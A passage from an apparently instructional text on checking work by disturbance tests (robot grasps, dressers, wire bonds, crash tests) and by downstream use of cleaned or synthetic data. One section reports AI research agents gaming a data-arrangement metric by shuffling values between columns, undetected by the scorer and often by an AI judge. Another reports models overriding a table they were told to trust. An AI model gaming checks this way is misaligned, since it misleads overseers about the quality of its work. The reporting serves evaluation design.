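The height of the push matters as much as its force. At 24 cm, 1.7 newtons is enough to tip the bottle. At 4 cm, tipping it would take 10 newtons, but with a friction coefficient of 0.6 the bottle slides at 6 newtons instead. A low push therefore tests the bottle's friction with the surface rather than its balance.

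How long the push lasts also matters, because the bottle falls back upright unless it tilts past about 18 degrees. If it behaves like a solid block 24 cm tall, a 5-newton push at a height of 12 cm topples it if the push lasts half a second, but only rocks it if the push lasts a tenth of a second.

Shaking the table gives different results from pushing the bottle. The bottle tips when the table's sideways acceleration exceeds *g* × (*b*/2) / *h*, or about 3.3 metres per second squared, whatever the bottle weighs. The table below compares the full bottle with an empty one that weighs 1 newton and has its centre of mass at the same height.

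| Sustained disturbance | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Push of 0.3 newtons at 12 cm | Stands | Stands |
| Push of 3 newtons at 12 cm | Stands | Falls |
| Push of 4 newtons at 12 cm | Falls | Falls |
| Table accelerates at 3 m/s² | Stands | Stands |
| Table accelerates at 4 m/s² | Falls | Falls |

Applying a fixed force disturbs light objects more than heavy ones, so this test suits a result that will sit where people will bump into it. Shaking is a suitable test for a result that will travel on a cart or lorry.

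### Choosing the disturbance

The best disturbances to test are those the result will face in ordinary use. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates dressers because they can tip over onto children, and its *Clothing Storage Units* describes the tests. In one, the tester applies 10 pounds of sideways force for 10 seconds at the highest handhold no more than 56 inches up. In another, the tester puts a block under the rear legs to imitate carpet, then hangs a 60-pound weight, representing a child, for 30 seconds on the drawer or door most likely to tip the unit.

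A dresser can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose it weighs 300 newtons and measures 45 cm from front to back, with its centre of mass midway. Its weight then resists tipping with a turning effect of 67.5 newton-metres. A 10-pound force applied at a height of 56 inches produces about 63 newton-metres, so the dresser stands. A 60-pound weight on a drawer that sticks out 35 cm produces about 93 newton-metres, so the dresser falls, even without counting the block and the weight of the open drawer.

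The inspector should also disturb slightly altered copies of the result, because a grip or a balance may work only in one exact position. *Hybrid Roller-Jamming Gripper for Object Acquisition and Retention Under Pose Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a test on a real robot. The gripper made 27 attempts per object, aiming three times at each of nine points in a grid around the object's estimated centre. An attempt succeeded only if the gripper lifted the object and held it through a fixed series of movements.

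A disturbance can undo a physical result even if nothing falls, so the check has to cover the goal itself. In *IORA* (2026), a simulated hand holds an object while a constant force pushes the object in each of six directions. The grasp fails if any push shifts or turns the object by more than a set amount.

### Shaking an arm that holds a chair

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARMFUL*, describe a robot arm that picks up chairs, baskets and boxes too large for its gripper. The arm wraps itself around the object, squeezes and lifts. To train the model that chooses the arm's position, they generated candidate positions in simulation. A position had to lift the object 10 cm clear of the table and hold it there for two seconds. It then had to pass this stress test:

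1. Run five trials, one with the exact position and four with each joint changed by up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees).
2. In each trial, lift the object and swing the arm about its base by 0.3 radians (17 degrees) to either side, for five cycles at 1.1 cycles per second.
3. Apply a force of 30 newtons to the object for half a second, in the direction that leads out of the arm's wrap.
4. Keep the position only if the arm holds the object throughout all five trials.

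If the swing is smooth, an object half a metre from the base has a peak sideways acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, or 70% of gravity. The 30-newton force equals the weight of about 3 kg. Yu and colleagues defined the force's direction relative to the arm, so every grasp was tested the same way wherever the object was. About 1.7 million arm positions for 793 objects passed.

They then tested the trained model in simulation on 140 objects from its training and 140 new ones, applying the same shake and force after each successful lift. They compared it with a fixed rule of wrapping the arm around the object at half its height, and with a method that copies a stored grasp from the most similar known object. They also trained a second version of the model on grasps that had passed only the lift.

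| Method | Training objects: lifted | Training objects: held after disturbance | New objects: lifted | New objects: held after disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on stress-tested grasps | 85.4% | 81.8% | 69.9% | 63.8% |
| Model trained on lift-only grasps | 81.5% | 76.7% | 67.4% | 61.6% |
| Copied grasp | Not tested | Not tested | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Wrap at half height | 54.6% | 46.4% | 54.3% | 45.5% |

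Between 4% and 16% of successful lifts did not survive the disturbance, depending on the method. The half-height wrap lost the largest share because it often left the object loose inside the arm.

Training on stress-tested grasps improved every result. Both training sets were the same size, so the benefit came from better examples. The stress-tested examples helped the arm lift more new objects, but it was no better at holding on to them once lifted. Both versions of the model kept hold of about 91% of the new objects they lifted.

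Yu and colleagues tested only lifting on the real robot. They made 100 attempts with ten IKEA objects, and in 70 of them the arm lifted the object and kept it off the table for two seconds. Nobody shook or pushed the objects, so all the evidence about disturbances comes from simulation.

The simulator gave every object the same mass and friction. When Yu and colleagues replayed the real arm's movements in simulation, the simulated arm made 76 lifts in 100 attempts, similar to the real arm's total. But two heavy, smooth objects slipped on the real robot, which lifted them in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 19 of 20 in the replay. The real arm lifted a fabric box nine times, while the simulated arm lifted it four times. Mass, friction and flexibility also affect whether a grasp survives a shake, so the simulated survival rates may be wrong for particular objects.

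### Shaking and pushing real objects

*2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper* (Goldberg, Ransing and colleagues, 2026) compares five combinations of gripper and planning method, with two attempts on each of ten real objects. After lifting an object, the arm swung it back and forth, first gently and then with three times the acceleration. The gripper then turned 90 degrees and the arm repeated the swings.

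If the object was still in the gripper, the researchers pressed a force gauge against the point farthest from the grip and measured the force needed to turn the object by 20 degrees. They recorded zero if the object had fallen or took less than 2 newtons to turn. The simple rule in the table is to grip the object across the middle of its outline.

| Gripper and planning method | Lifted (of 20) | Held after shaking (of 20) | Average turning force (newtons) |
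|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow jaws, simple rule | 14 | 11 | 1.20 |
| Two wide jaws, simple rule | 10 | 8 | 1.46 |
| Three-contact gripper, simple rule | 13 | 12 | 2.50 |
| Three-contact gripper, planned from a 2D outline | 19 | 18 | 3.95 |
| Three-contact gripper, planned from a 3D model | 20 | 19 | 3.20 |

Eight of the 76 lifted objects fell during the shake, so a check that stopped at the lift would have passed eight fragile grasps.

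The methods ranked differently on the shake and the gauge. The narrow jaws kept more objects through the shake, but the wide jaws held their surviving objects more firmly, with an average turning force of about 3.7 newtons compared with 2.2 for the narrow jaws. With 20 attempts per method, differences of one or two objects could easily be chance. For a customer whose robot will press a tool against a surface, the gauge matters more than the shake.

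### Pulling on a joint

A connection can look sound but come loose when pulled. In *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a machine that pushes the metal ends of a ribbon cable into plastic connectors, where they should lock. They counted a trial as successful if the cable was fully engaged and had no visible defects, and 67 of 80 trials succeeded. The criterion didn't include a pull test, so a terminal that looked seated but hadn't locked could have passed.

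Engineers often check finished parts by *proof loading*: applying a set load once and rejecting any part that fails. *Nondestructive Bond Pull* (2013), Method 2023.7 of the US military standard MIL-STD-883, applies this to the tiny wires that connect a chip to its package. The operator places a hook under a wire, pulls with the specified force for at most one second and looks for a break. The normal procedure tests every wire, and a single broken bond disqualifies the device unless the rules allow repairs.

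The pulling force is normally 80% of the minimum strength that the standard requires. For gold wire a thousandth of an inch thick, it is 2.4 grams-force (the weight of 2.4 grams), which implies a required strength of 3.0. A bond that would break at 2.7 is too weak but still passes, because the force is kept below the required strength to protect sound bonds. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Nondestructive Pull Testing of Wire Bonds*, a similar civilian procedure withdrawn in 2023, states that the test does not damage acceptable bonds.

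Two of the military method's rules would also be useful outside electronics. The operator must pull the wires before adding any glue or coating that would make the bonds seem stronger, just as an inspector should test a mug after the gripper has let go. If the operator pulls a bond harder than the specified force and tolerance allow, the bond must be discarded but not counted as a failure, because it may have been sound before the test.

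Even a long-established test force may have a weak basis. Grosskopf explains in *JEDEC's Generation of Wire Bond Pull Test Methods* that the minimum strengths came from tests of a few wire sizes more than 50 years ago, and that the standard's writers extrapolated those results to many other sizes. The Department of Defense's *Mechanical Test Methods for Microcircuits Part 2* (2019) has since replaced the edition that contains the 2013 method.

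### Damage, resets and directions

A disturbance test can break the thing it is meant to check. Scharton (1997), in *Force Limited Vibration Testing Monograph*, reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began limiting the force of its shaking machines in 1990, after a component failed during a test. The laboratory often tests the equipment that will fly, according to *Force limited vibration testing*, and there may be no spare. Yu and colleagues removed the top plate from one IKEA object because only two small adhesive dots held it on, and it could have fallen during a lift.

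One solution is to test a duplicate. When a hook can't reach some of the wires in a device, the bond-pull method lets the manufacturer make similar wires on a separate test piece, at the same time and with the same operator and settings. A failure on the test piece counts as a failure of the product. A customer could likewise ask a robot to build two stacks of bowls, then choose at random which one to shake.

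Each push needs a fresh placement, because the previous push may have moved the object without toppling it and so changed the starting state. Testing five altered copies in six directions therefore takes 30 placements. At two minutes each, that is an hour of robot time for one result. Simulation is much faster. Yu and colleagues generated and tested their whole dataset in about three and a half days on one graphics card.

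Pushing in six directions will often miss a narrow weakness. Suppose a grasp fails only if the push comes within 30 degrees of one direction, and all directions are equally likely. Pushing up, down, left, right, forward and back will find the weakness about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% for a single push.

Physics can reduce the number of directions an inspector has to test. *Stable Object Placement Planning from Contact Point Robustness* (Nadeau and Kelly, 2024) calculates the force that would make an object slide or topple when something pushes a given point in a given direction. A freestanding object topples over one of the edges of the shape formed by its contact points. An inspector can therefore find its weakest direction at a given height with one horizontal push straight across each edge, which takes four pushes for a box and three for a three-legged stool.

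Calculating how much force an object can withstand is less reliable when objects support one another. Nadeau and Kelly had a robot arm build structures from irregular wooden pieces, and all 33 placements that it completed without slipping or colliding stayed up. Nobody deliberately pushed the structures, but the arm accidentally hit one in a direction in which, according to the calculation, it could withstand unlimited force, and it all collapsed. A likely reason is that the method considers each object separately. *Robustness Assessment of Assemblies in Frictional Contact* (2024) presents a later method that estimates the maximum force the whole assembly can withstand.

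### Designs tuned to a known test

A worker who knows the disturbance in advance can prepare for that one and neglect the others. Car makers are a well-documented example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a test in which a barrier hits the front corner on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating on that side, while three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

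In the worst of the cars, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches farther into the passenger's side than into the driver's side. Visual inspection would not have been enough to find the problem, because some cars that looked symmetrical also performed much worse on the untested side.

The original test was still useful. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that drivers of cars with good ratings were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with poor ones. IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017, and in one later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings for that side, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

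The simulated results for the wrapping arm have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues used the same shake and force to select the training grasps and to evaluate the trained model. A push from another direction would have been a more independent test.

An inspector can reduce tuning to the test by publishing the range of possible disturbances and drawing the actual ones at random after delivery. The worker then knows that a push of up to 4 newtons may come from any side, but doesn't know which side it will be. Some disturbances will still fall outside the range. For example, a shelf that survives every sideways push may come off its hooks when someone lifts it.

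### When a harsh test fails adequate work

Any placement will fail if the push is strong enough, so a failure may show only that the test was too harsh. A NASA handbook on vibration testing acknowledges that traditional tests screen out parts that would fail in flight but often break parts that would have survived. These tests prescribe how far and how fast the part must move. When the part resonates, the laboratory machine pushes as hard as necessary to maintain that motion, whereas a spacecraft's own structure would give way a little. NASA's remedy is to limit the machine's force and add a stated safety margin to realistic conditions.

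But a high failure rate doesn't prove that a test is unfair. In 2022, CPSC issued a rule that it expected nearly all dressers on the market to fail, according to International Trade Today (2022). A different standard later replaced that rule. If children do hang from open drawers, the problem may be the dressers rather than the test. The inspector has to compare the test with what happens in use, for example by measuring how hard people bump the table where the bottle will stand. If 99% of bumps are below 2 newtons, a 3-newton test leaves a sensible margin, and a 10-newton test would reject bottles that are good enough.

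If damage is acceptable, the inspector can increase the force until the result fails and report that force instead of a pass or fail. A café and a ship's kitchen can then apply different limits to the same measurement.

A test is also stricter when more trials must succeed. If a grasp has a 90% chance of surviving each trial and the trials are independent, it will survive all five only 59% of the time. Requiring all five makes sense for building a training set, because rejected grasps are easy to replace. For grading a single delivery, the inspector might allow one failure in five. The same grasp would then pass 92% of the time. However, a grasp that survives only half its trials would pass 19% of the time, up from 3%.

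## Testing data by using it

An inspector can test a table of numbers by using it for a task and checking whether the result is right. This downstream check can expose wrong contents that an inspection of the table's form would miss.

### How a wrong table passes inspection

Automated checks on data usually cover format, missing values and distributions. The river table passes a format check even though its unit is wrong. A worker can pass a check for missing values by filling every blank with the column's average. A wrong value can pass a distribution check if it is common, such as 70 kg for a patient who weighs 50 kg.

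One of the five problems in the audit by Meng and colleagues was to arrange a table so that a language model could process its rows with less computation. The model processes each row as text, and when a row begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software can reuse part of the earlier computation. A program can legitimately increase this reuse by putting columns with many repeated values first. Some programs instead moved values between columns within a row. The scorer checked the number of rows and the total number of characters, and neither had changed.

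An invented table of parcels shows the damage. Each row lists the city a parcel came from, then the city it went to.

| Parcel | Original: from | Original: to | Shuffled: from | Shuffled: to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leeds | York | Leeds | York |
| B | York | Leeds | Leeds | York |
| C | Leeds | Bath | Leeds | Bath |

After the shuffle, every row begins with "Leeds", so the software can reuse more text. The table still has three rows, the same number of characters, no blanks and only real cities. But an ordinary query that counts parcels sent from York to Leeds exposes the error, because it returns one on the original table and none on the shuffled table.

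Comparing each column's distribution with the original would also catch this shuffle, because York disappears from the first column. But it would miss a swap of the destinations of parcels A and B, which leaves each column's distribution unchanged. The query catches the swap because its answer depends on both columns together.

Reading the code was less reliable. DeepScientist, AI-Researcher and ScientistOne each produced a program that used this trick. Meng and colleagues had an AI judge read each program five times. The judge flagged AI-Researcher's program in a majority of readings, but flagged DeepScientist's in only two and ScientistOne's in one. Gaming the metric also became more common when ScientistOne could score more solutions to this task. An auditor flagged almost none of the solutions for it when the limit was 100, about 50% when it was 200 and about 70% when it was 500, although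 each figure comes from a single run.

### Running one task on several versions of the data

A single query can show that a table is wrong. To measure how much a cleaning job helped, the inspector needs a fuller test:

1. Choose a task that the data's users will carry out, and fix the model and its settings.
2. Set aside test records with trustworthy answers before any cleaning starts.
3. Train the model on the raw data, on the cleaned data and, where possible, on data known to be correct.
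4. Score every version on the same test records.
5. Repeat with several random seeds or splits, and compare the versions within each repeat.

If *S* is the score, the share of lost performance that the cleaning recovers is

*R* = (*S*<sub>cleaned</sub> − *S*<sub>raw</sub>) / (*S*<sub>correct</sub> − *S*<sub>raw</sub>)

A value of 100% means the cleaned data work as well as correct data, and a negative value means the cleaning made them worse. If the raw and correct data give nearly the same score, the denominator is close to zero and small random differences can make the value huge. The inspector should then report the scores instead.

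Liang, Zhang and colleagues ran all three versions in *Confidence-Based Materials Data Quality Assessment via Domain Knowledge and Graph-Structured Learning* (2026). They took crystal records that they treated as correct and corrupted half of the training records. Some received extreme or impossible values, and others received contradictory descriptions of the crystal's shape. All the corrupted records also received large random errors in the energy the model had to learn to predict. The researchers then removed records that broke simple rules, such as those with an angle outside 30 to 150 degrees or two stored versions of a length that differed by more than 5%.

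The main test used MACE, a neural network that predicts energy from the positions of atoms. Its R², the share of variation in energy that the predictions explain, was 0.590 with the corrupted data and 0.939 with the correct data. Screening with the rules raised it by 0.291, to 0.880. The recovered share is therefore

*R* = 0.291 / (0.939 − 0.590) ≈ 83%

The 95% interval for the gain, based on five splits, runs from 0.210 to 0.371. If the 0.349 gap were exact, that interval would correspond to recovering between 60% and 106% of the gap.

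Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that combines many decision trees. The table gives the recovered shares calculated from their scores. Isolation Forest and PCA are general methods for finding unusual records.

| Screening method | MACE | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 83% | 66% |
| Rules plus a graph-based model | 65% | 61% |
| Isolation Forest | 20% | 2% |
| PCA | −4% | −26% |
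| Random deletion of as many records as the rules removed | −91% | −51% |

Random deletion is an important control for any cleaning method that removes records. Here, deleting records at random made the predictions worse, so the rules helped because they removed the right records. The loss of data probably explains part of the 17% that the rules failed to recover with MACE. The rules kept about 1,158 of 2,256 crystals, and deleting a corrupted record doesn't restore the correct one.

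Finding errors more accurately did not guarantee better predictions. In the decision-tree experiment, the graph-based method ranked corrupted records slightly more accurately than the rules alone, but its recovered share was slightly lower. The difference in R² was small enough to be due to chance.

The 83% is probably higher than the rules would achieve on an ordinary database. The researchers added the errors themselves, some in the exact form the rules check for. Because the same records received faulty inputs and faulty energies, removing records with strange inputs also removed the wrong energies. In a real database, a record with a wrong energy may have correct inputs.

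### When cleaning makes predictions worse

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) had already tested cleaning methods on data with real errors. Using real errors avoids the artificial patterns of inserted errors, but there is usually no correct version of the data for comparison. They used 14 datasets, five kinds of error and seven kinds of model, with 20 random splits for each comparison. Only one dataset had real labelling errors, so they added wrong labels to four others.

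Filling in missing values was significantly better than deleting incomplete records in 49% of 294 comparisons, significantly worse in 24% and not clearly different in the rest. The dataset made a large difference. Filling in values helped in 86% of comparisons on census data, but on a dataset of baby products it helped in 57% and hurt in 43%.

The effect of cleaning also depended on the model. Replacing outliers with estimated values helped a nearest-neighbour model in 52% of comparisons and hurt it in 5%. This type of model compares records by distance, so one extreme value can change which records count as similar. The same kind of cleaning helped AdaBoost, which combines many simple models, in 12% of comparisons and hurt it in 18%.

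Across all models, outlier cleaning made no significant difference in 61% of comparisons. Judging data work by whether it changes a model's score can therefore lead to rejecting sound work. If a worker corrects 500 postcodes but the model barely uses postcodes, the score won't change even though every correction is right.

### Whether to clean the test set

CleanML compared a model trained on dirty data with one trained on cleaned data by scoring both on a cleaned test set. This can favour the model trained on cleaned data, because the same program has altered its training and test records in similar ways. Test inputs should be prepared in the same way as the records the model will receive in use. They should stay dirty if new records will arrive dirty and nobody will clean them, and go through the cleaning program if every new record will.

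*Cleaning Logs for Downstream Tasks (Registered Report)* (Yazdi, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test log cleaning using the second approach. Logs are records of a computer system's activity. A tool will identify messages in the training logs that are unrelated to the events around them, such as a regular report that memory is normal. The researchers will then remove matching messages from both the training and test logs, and run the same analysis programs on the cleaned and original logs to compare the results.

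Cleaning can remove the hard cases along with the noise. Suppose a test log covers 100 periods, ten of which contain a failure, and three of those failures show up only in the memory messages. If cleaning removes these messages, a detector can find at most seven failures. Its score can be no higher than 70% if the scorer still counts all ten, so the loss is visible. But if periods with no remaining messages are dropped from the test, a detector that finds the other seven failures can score 100%, which hides the loss.

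A cleaning program that is allowed to delete test records or change their labels can improve a score by making the test easier. The inspector should therefore choose the test cases and their answers from the original data, and count every case whatever the program does to it.

### Agents that clean data without a correct version

Most organisations have no correct copy of their data. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) tested seven ways of cleaning data without one. The August 2026 experiment used financial, medical and radiation-monitoring data, with and without added errors. Each test was repeated three times, for a total of 126 runs. Each corrupted dataset contained 30 to 33 added errors and five unusual but valid values.

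Six of the seven set-ups used a language model, and the seventh ran only fixed checks for problems such as duplicates and impossible values. The table gives average results for five set-ups on the corrupted data.

| Set-up | Flags that were correct | Added errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks, no language model | 69% | 48% | 0.56 |
| Language model with column names and sample rows | 7% | 1% | 0.01 |
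| Language model with summary statistics | 73% | 20% | 0.31 |
| The same, plus programs to run checks | 88% | 27% | 0.40 |
| The same, plus reference documents and a cautious repair policy | 89% | 30% | 0.42 |

The fixed checks found the most errors, but they also changed some valid values. Once the language models could run checks, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Only one set-up ever proposed the known correct value when repairing an error, at an average rate of 2.8%. Repair is difficult partly because a table often contains too little information to reconstruct a deleted number.

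The most cautious set-up made no harmful changes to the corrupted data because it made no repairs. In a downstream check it would recover 0%, unless a person acted on its warnings. It was also slow, averaging 139 seconds per run on the original data, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the fixed checks.

Fadlallah used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest agents. But stronger models have a different weakness, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning or Recalling?*. In one of their tests, a film table gave a range of years where it should have given a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the expected year for 91% of real films. When the researchers replaced the names with invented ones but kept the years, it was right for only 18%. Always choosing the middle year would have been right for 88%.

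A good score on a public table of films or hospitals is therefore weak evidence that a model can clean a company's customer records. The model may also overwrite values it should keep. The researchers gave 57 well-known films the wrong director and treated those entries as the official record. Under ordinary instructions, four commercial models restored the real director in 68% to 100% of cases. When told to trust the table, GPT-6.1-Sol never restored the real director, but the other three models still did so in up to 40% of cases.

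*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, concludes that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented corrections and against errors that build up from step to step.

### Testing synthetic data on real cases

Organisations often use synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones, to avoid sharing personal details. The established way to check such data by using it is to train a model on the synthetic records and test it on real ones. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) does this with three kinds of model and divides their average score by the average for the same models trained on real data. For classification, the score is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

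Dividing the AUROC from synthetic data by the AUROC from real data makes poor synthetic data look better than they are, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If real data give 0.90 and synthetic data give 0.70, the ratio is 78%, but the synthetic data provide only half of the improvement over guessing (0.20 out of 0.40).

A generator that copied its training records would do very well on this test but protect nobody's privacy. *TAGAL* (2025) therefore removes synthetic records identical to real ones before testing, though near-copies can remain.

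Later tests measure more than accuracy. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) compares which columns matter most to models trained on real and synthetic data. Two models can be equally accurate while one relies on income and the other on postcode, and their predictions may differ when people move house. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) tests synthetic data with the kinds of analysis that statistical offices do. It compares counts for single columns and pairs of columns, and checks how much the confidence intervals of regression results overlap.

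### What the check costs

Cleaning data can take much less time than testing the result. Liang and colleagues' screening program processed 16,000 records in about 7.5 seconds, but comparing seven versions of the data on five splits required training MACE 35 times. A smaller check with three versions, five seeds and two models needs 30 training runs, which may take minutes for a simple model but may be impractical for a large neural network.

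Language models add a modest cost. *TabClean* (2026) describes a system in which they write reusable cleaning programs. The average cost per dataset was $0.96 with a mixture of models, $1.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cleaned best, and $11.63 with Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive option.

The known-correct version is often the hardest part to obtain. An inspector who can't get one for the whole dataset can correct a few hundred test records by hand and use them to compare only the raw and cleaned training data. This shows whether the cleaning helped, but not how much damage remains.

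### Errors that one task cannot reveal

A downstream check can detect only errors that affect the chosen task. Suppose someone trains and tests a decision tree on the river table, with every depth in feet but labelled as metres. The tree only compares depths with thresholds, so it works equally well in either unit, but a flood model that calculates the volume of water would not. Testing the tree on records from an independent source, with depths in metres, would expose the error.

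An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a test set has 950 adults and 50 children, and a model is right for 80% of each group. Cleaning then removes unusually low body weights from the training data, most of which belong to children. Accuracy falls to 50% for children but rises to 82% for adults, so overall accuracy rises from 80% to 80.4%. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) recommends reporting results for each class and checking whether rare classes are present. The inspector should do the same for groups of people or places that matter to the data's users.

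A worker who knows which model the inspector will use can tune the data cleaning to that model. If the worker tries 20 cleaning methods and keeps the one that gives AdaBoost the best score, the gain may disappear with a nearest-neighbour model. Hiding the test answers reduces tuning to particular records, but the worker can still tune to the model. Keeping one of the inspector's models secret until delivery makes tuning to the model harder.

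Errors can also cancel each other out. If a cleaning program moves $100 of sales from one shop's records to another's, the company's total stays correct, but a manager who uses the same table to decide which shop to close may choose the wrong one.

### Choosing several unlike tasks

Using several tasks reduces all these risks if they depend on the data in different ways. *TabFORGE* (2026) averages results over a varied set of models to reduce the bias of any one of them. Adding models may not be enough. TAGAL and *Creation begins with understanding* each use three models, but these normally all consist of decision trees, so they may all be insensitive to units.

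Yazdi and colleagues chose two tasks that use logs differently. One reconstructs the normal sequence of steps in a program, and the other looks for signs of failure. A message that disrupts the reconstruction could be the only warning of a fault. For the river table, an inspector could combine a predictive model, a calculation of water volume and a query for the deepest point on each river.

The inspector should report each task's result separately and set a minimum score for each task that matters. If cleaning the data raises one task's score by ten points and lowers another's by eight, the average improves, but the data is worse for the people who depend on the second task.

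### Checking records against their source

Some errors affect none of the chosen tasks, and sometimes the supposedly correct data are wrong. Yang and colleagues found the second problem in Rayyan, a widely used test table of 1,000 biomedical articles. It has a dirty version and a reference version, and cleaning programs are scored on how well they turn the dirty version into the reference. The two differ in 948 cells, 722 of them dates. In the reference, 1/1/13 becomes 1/13/01, which puts the month where the year should be.

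The researchers sampled 279 of the differing cells and looked up the articles in PubMed, a database of medical literature. They found a matching title for 152. After weighting for the different kinds of error, they estimated that about 95% of the reference values failed the check. Of the 44 dates they could match, the dirty version had the right publication year for 42, and the reference had the wrong year for 43. These figures cover only cells where the versions differ, and the table's documentation doesn't explain exactly what the date column means, but the errors are common enough to make the reference unsafe as a standard.

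Scoring against the reference had also given credit for wrong repairs. Of the 461 TabClean repairs that matched the reference, 434 reproduced the faulty date conversion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored a journal's correct identification number from "Mar-22" and got no credit, because the reference value was "22-Mar".

Checking records against their source requires no model and no assumption about how people will use the data. For the river table, the source might be the surveyor's notebook. If an inspector checks 60 random records and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. A rare group needs its own sample, since 60 random records may include only one or two of its members.

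Changed cells also need a separate sample. If a cleaning program changed 500 of 100,000 cells, a random sample of 100 cells would include, on average, only 0.5 changed cells. Checking 50 changed cells shows how often the program's corrections were right, and checking 50 unchanged cells gives a rough idea of what it missed.
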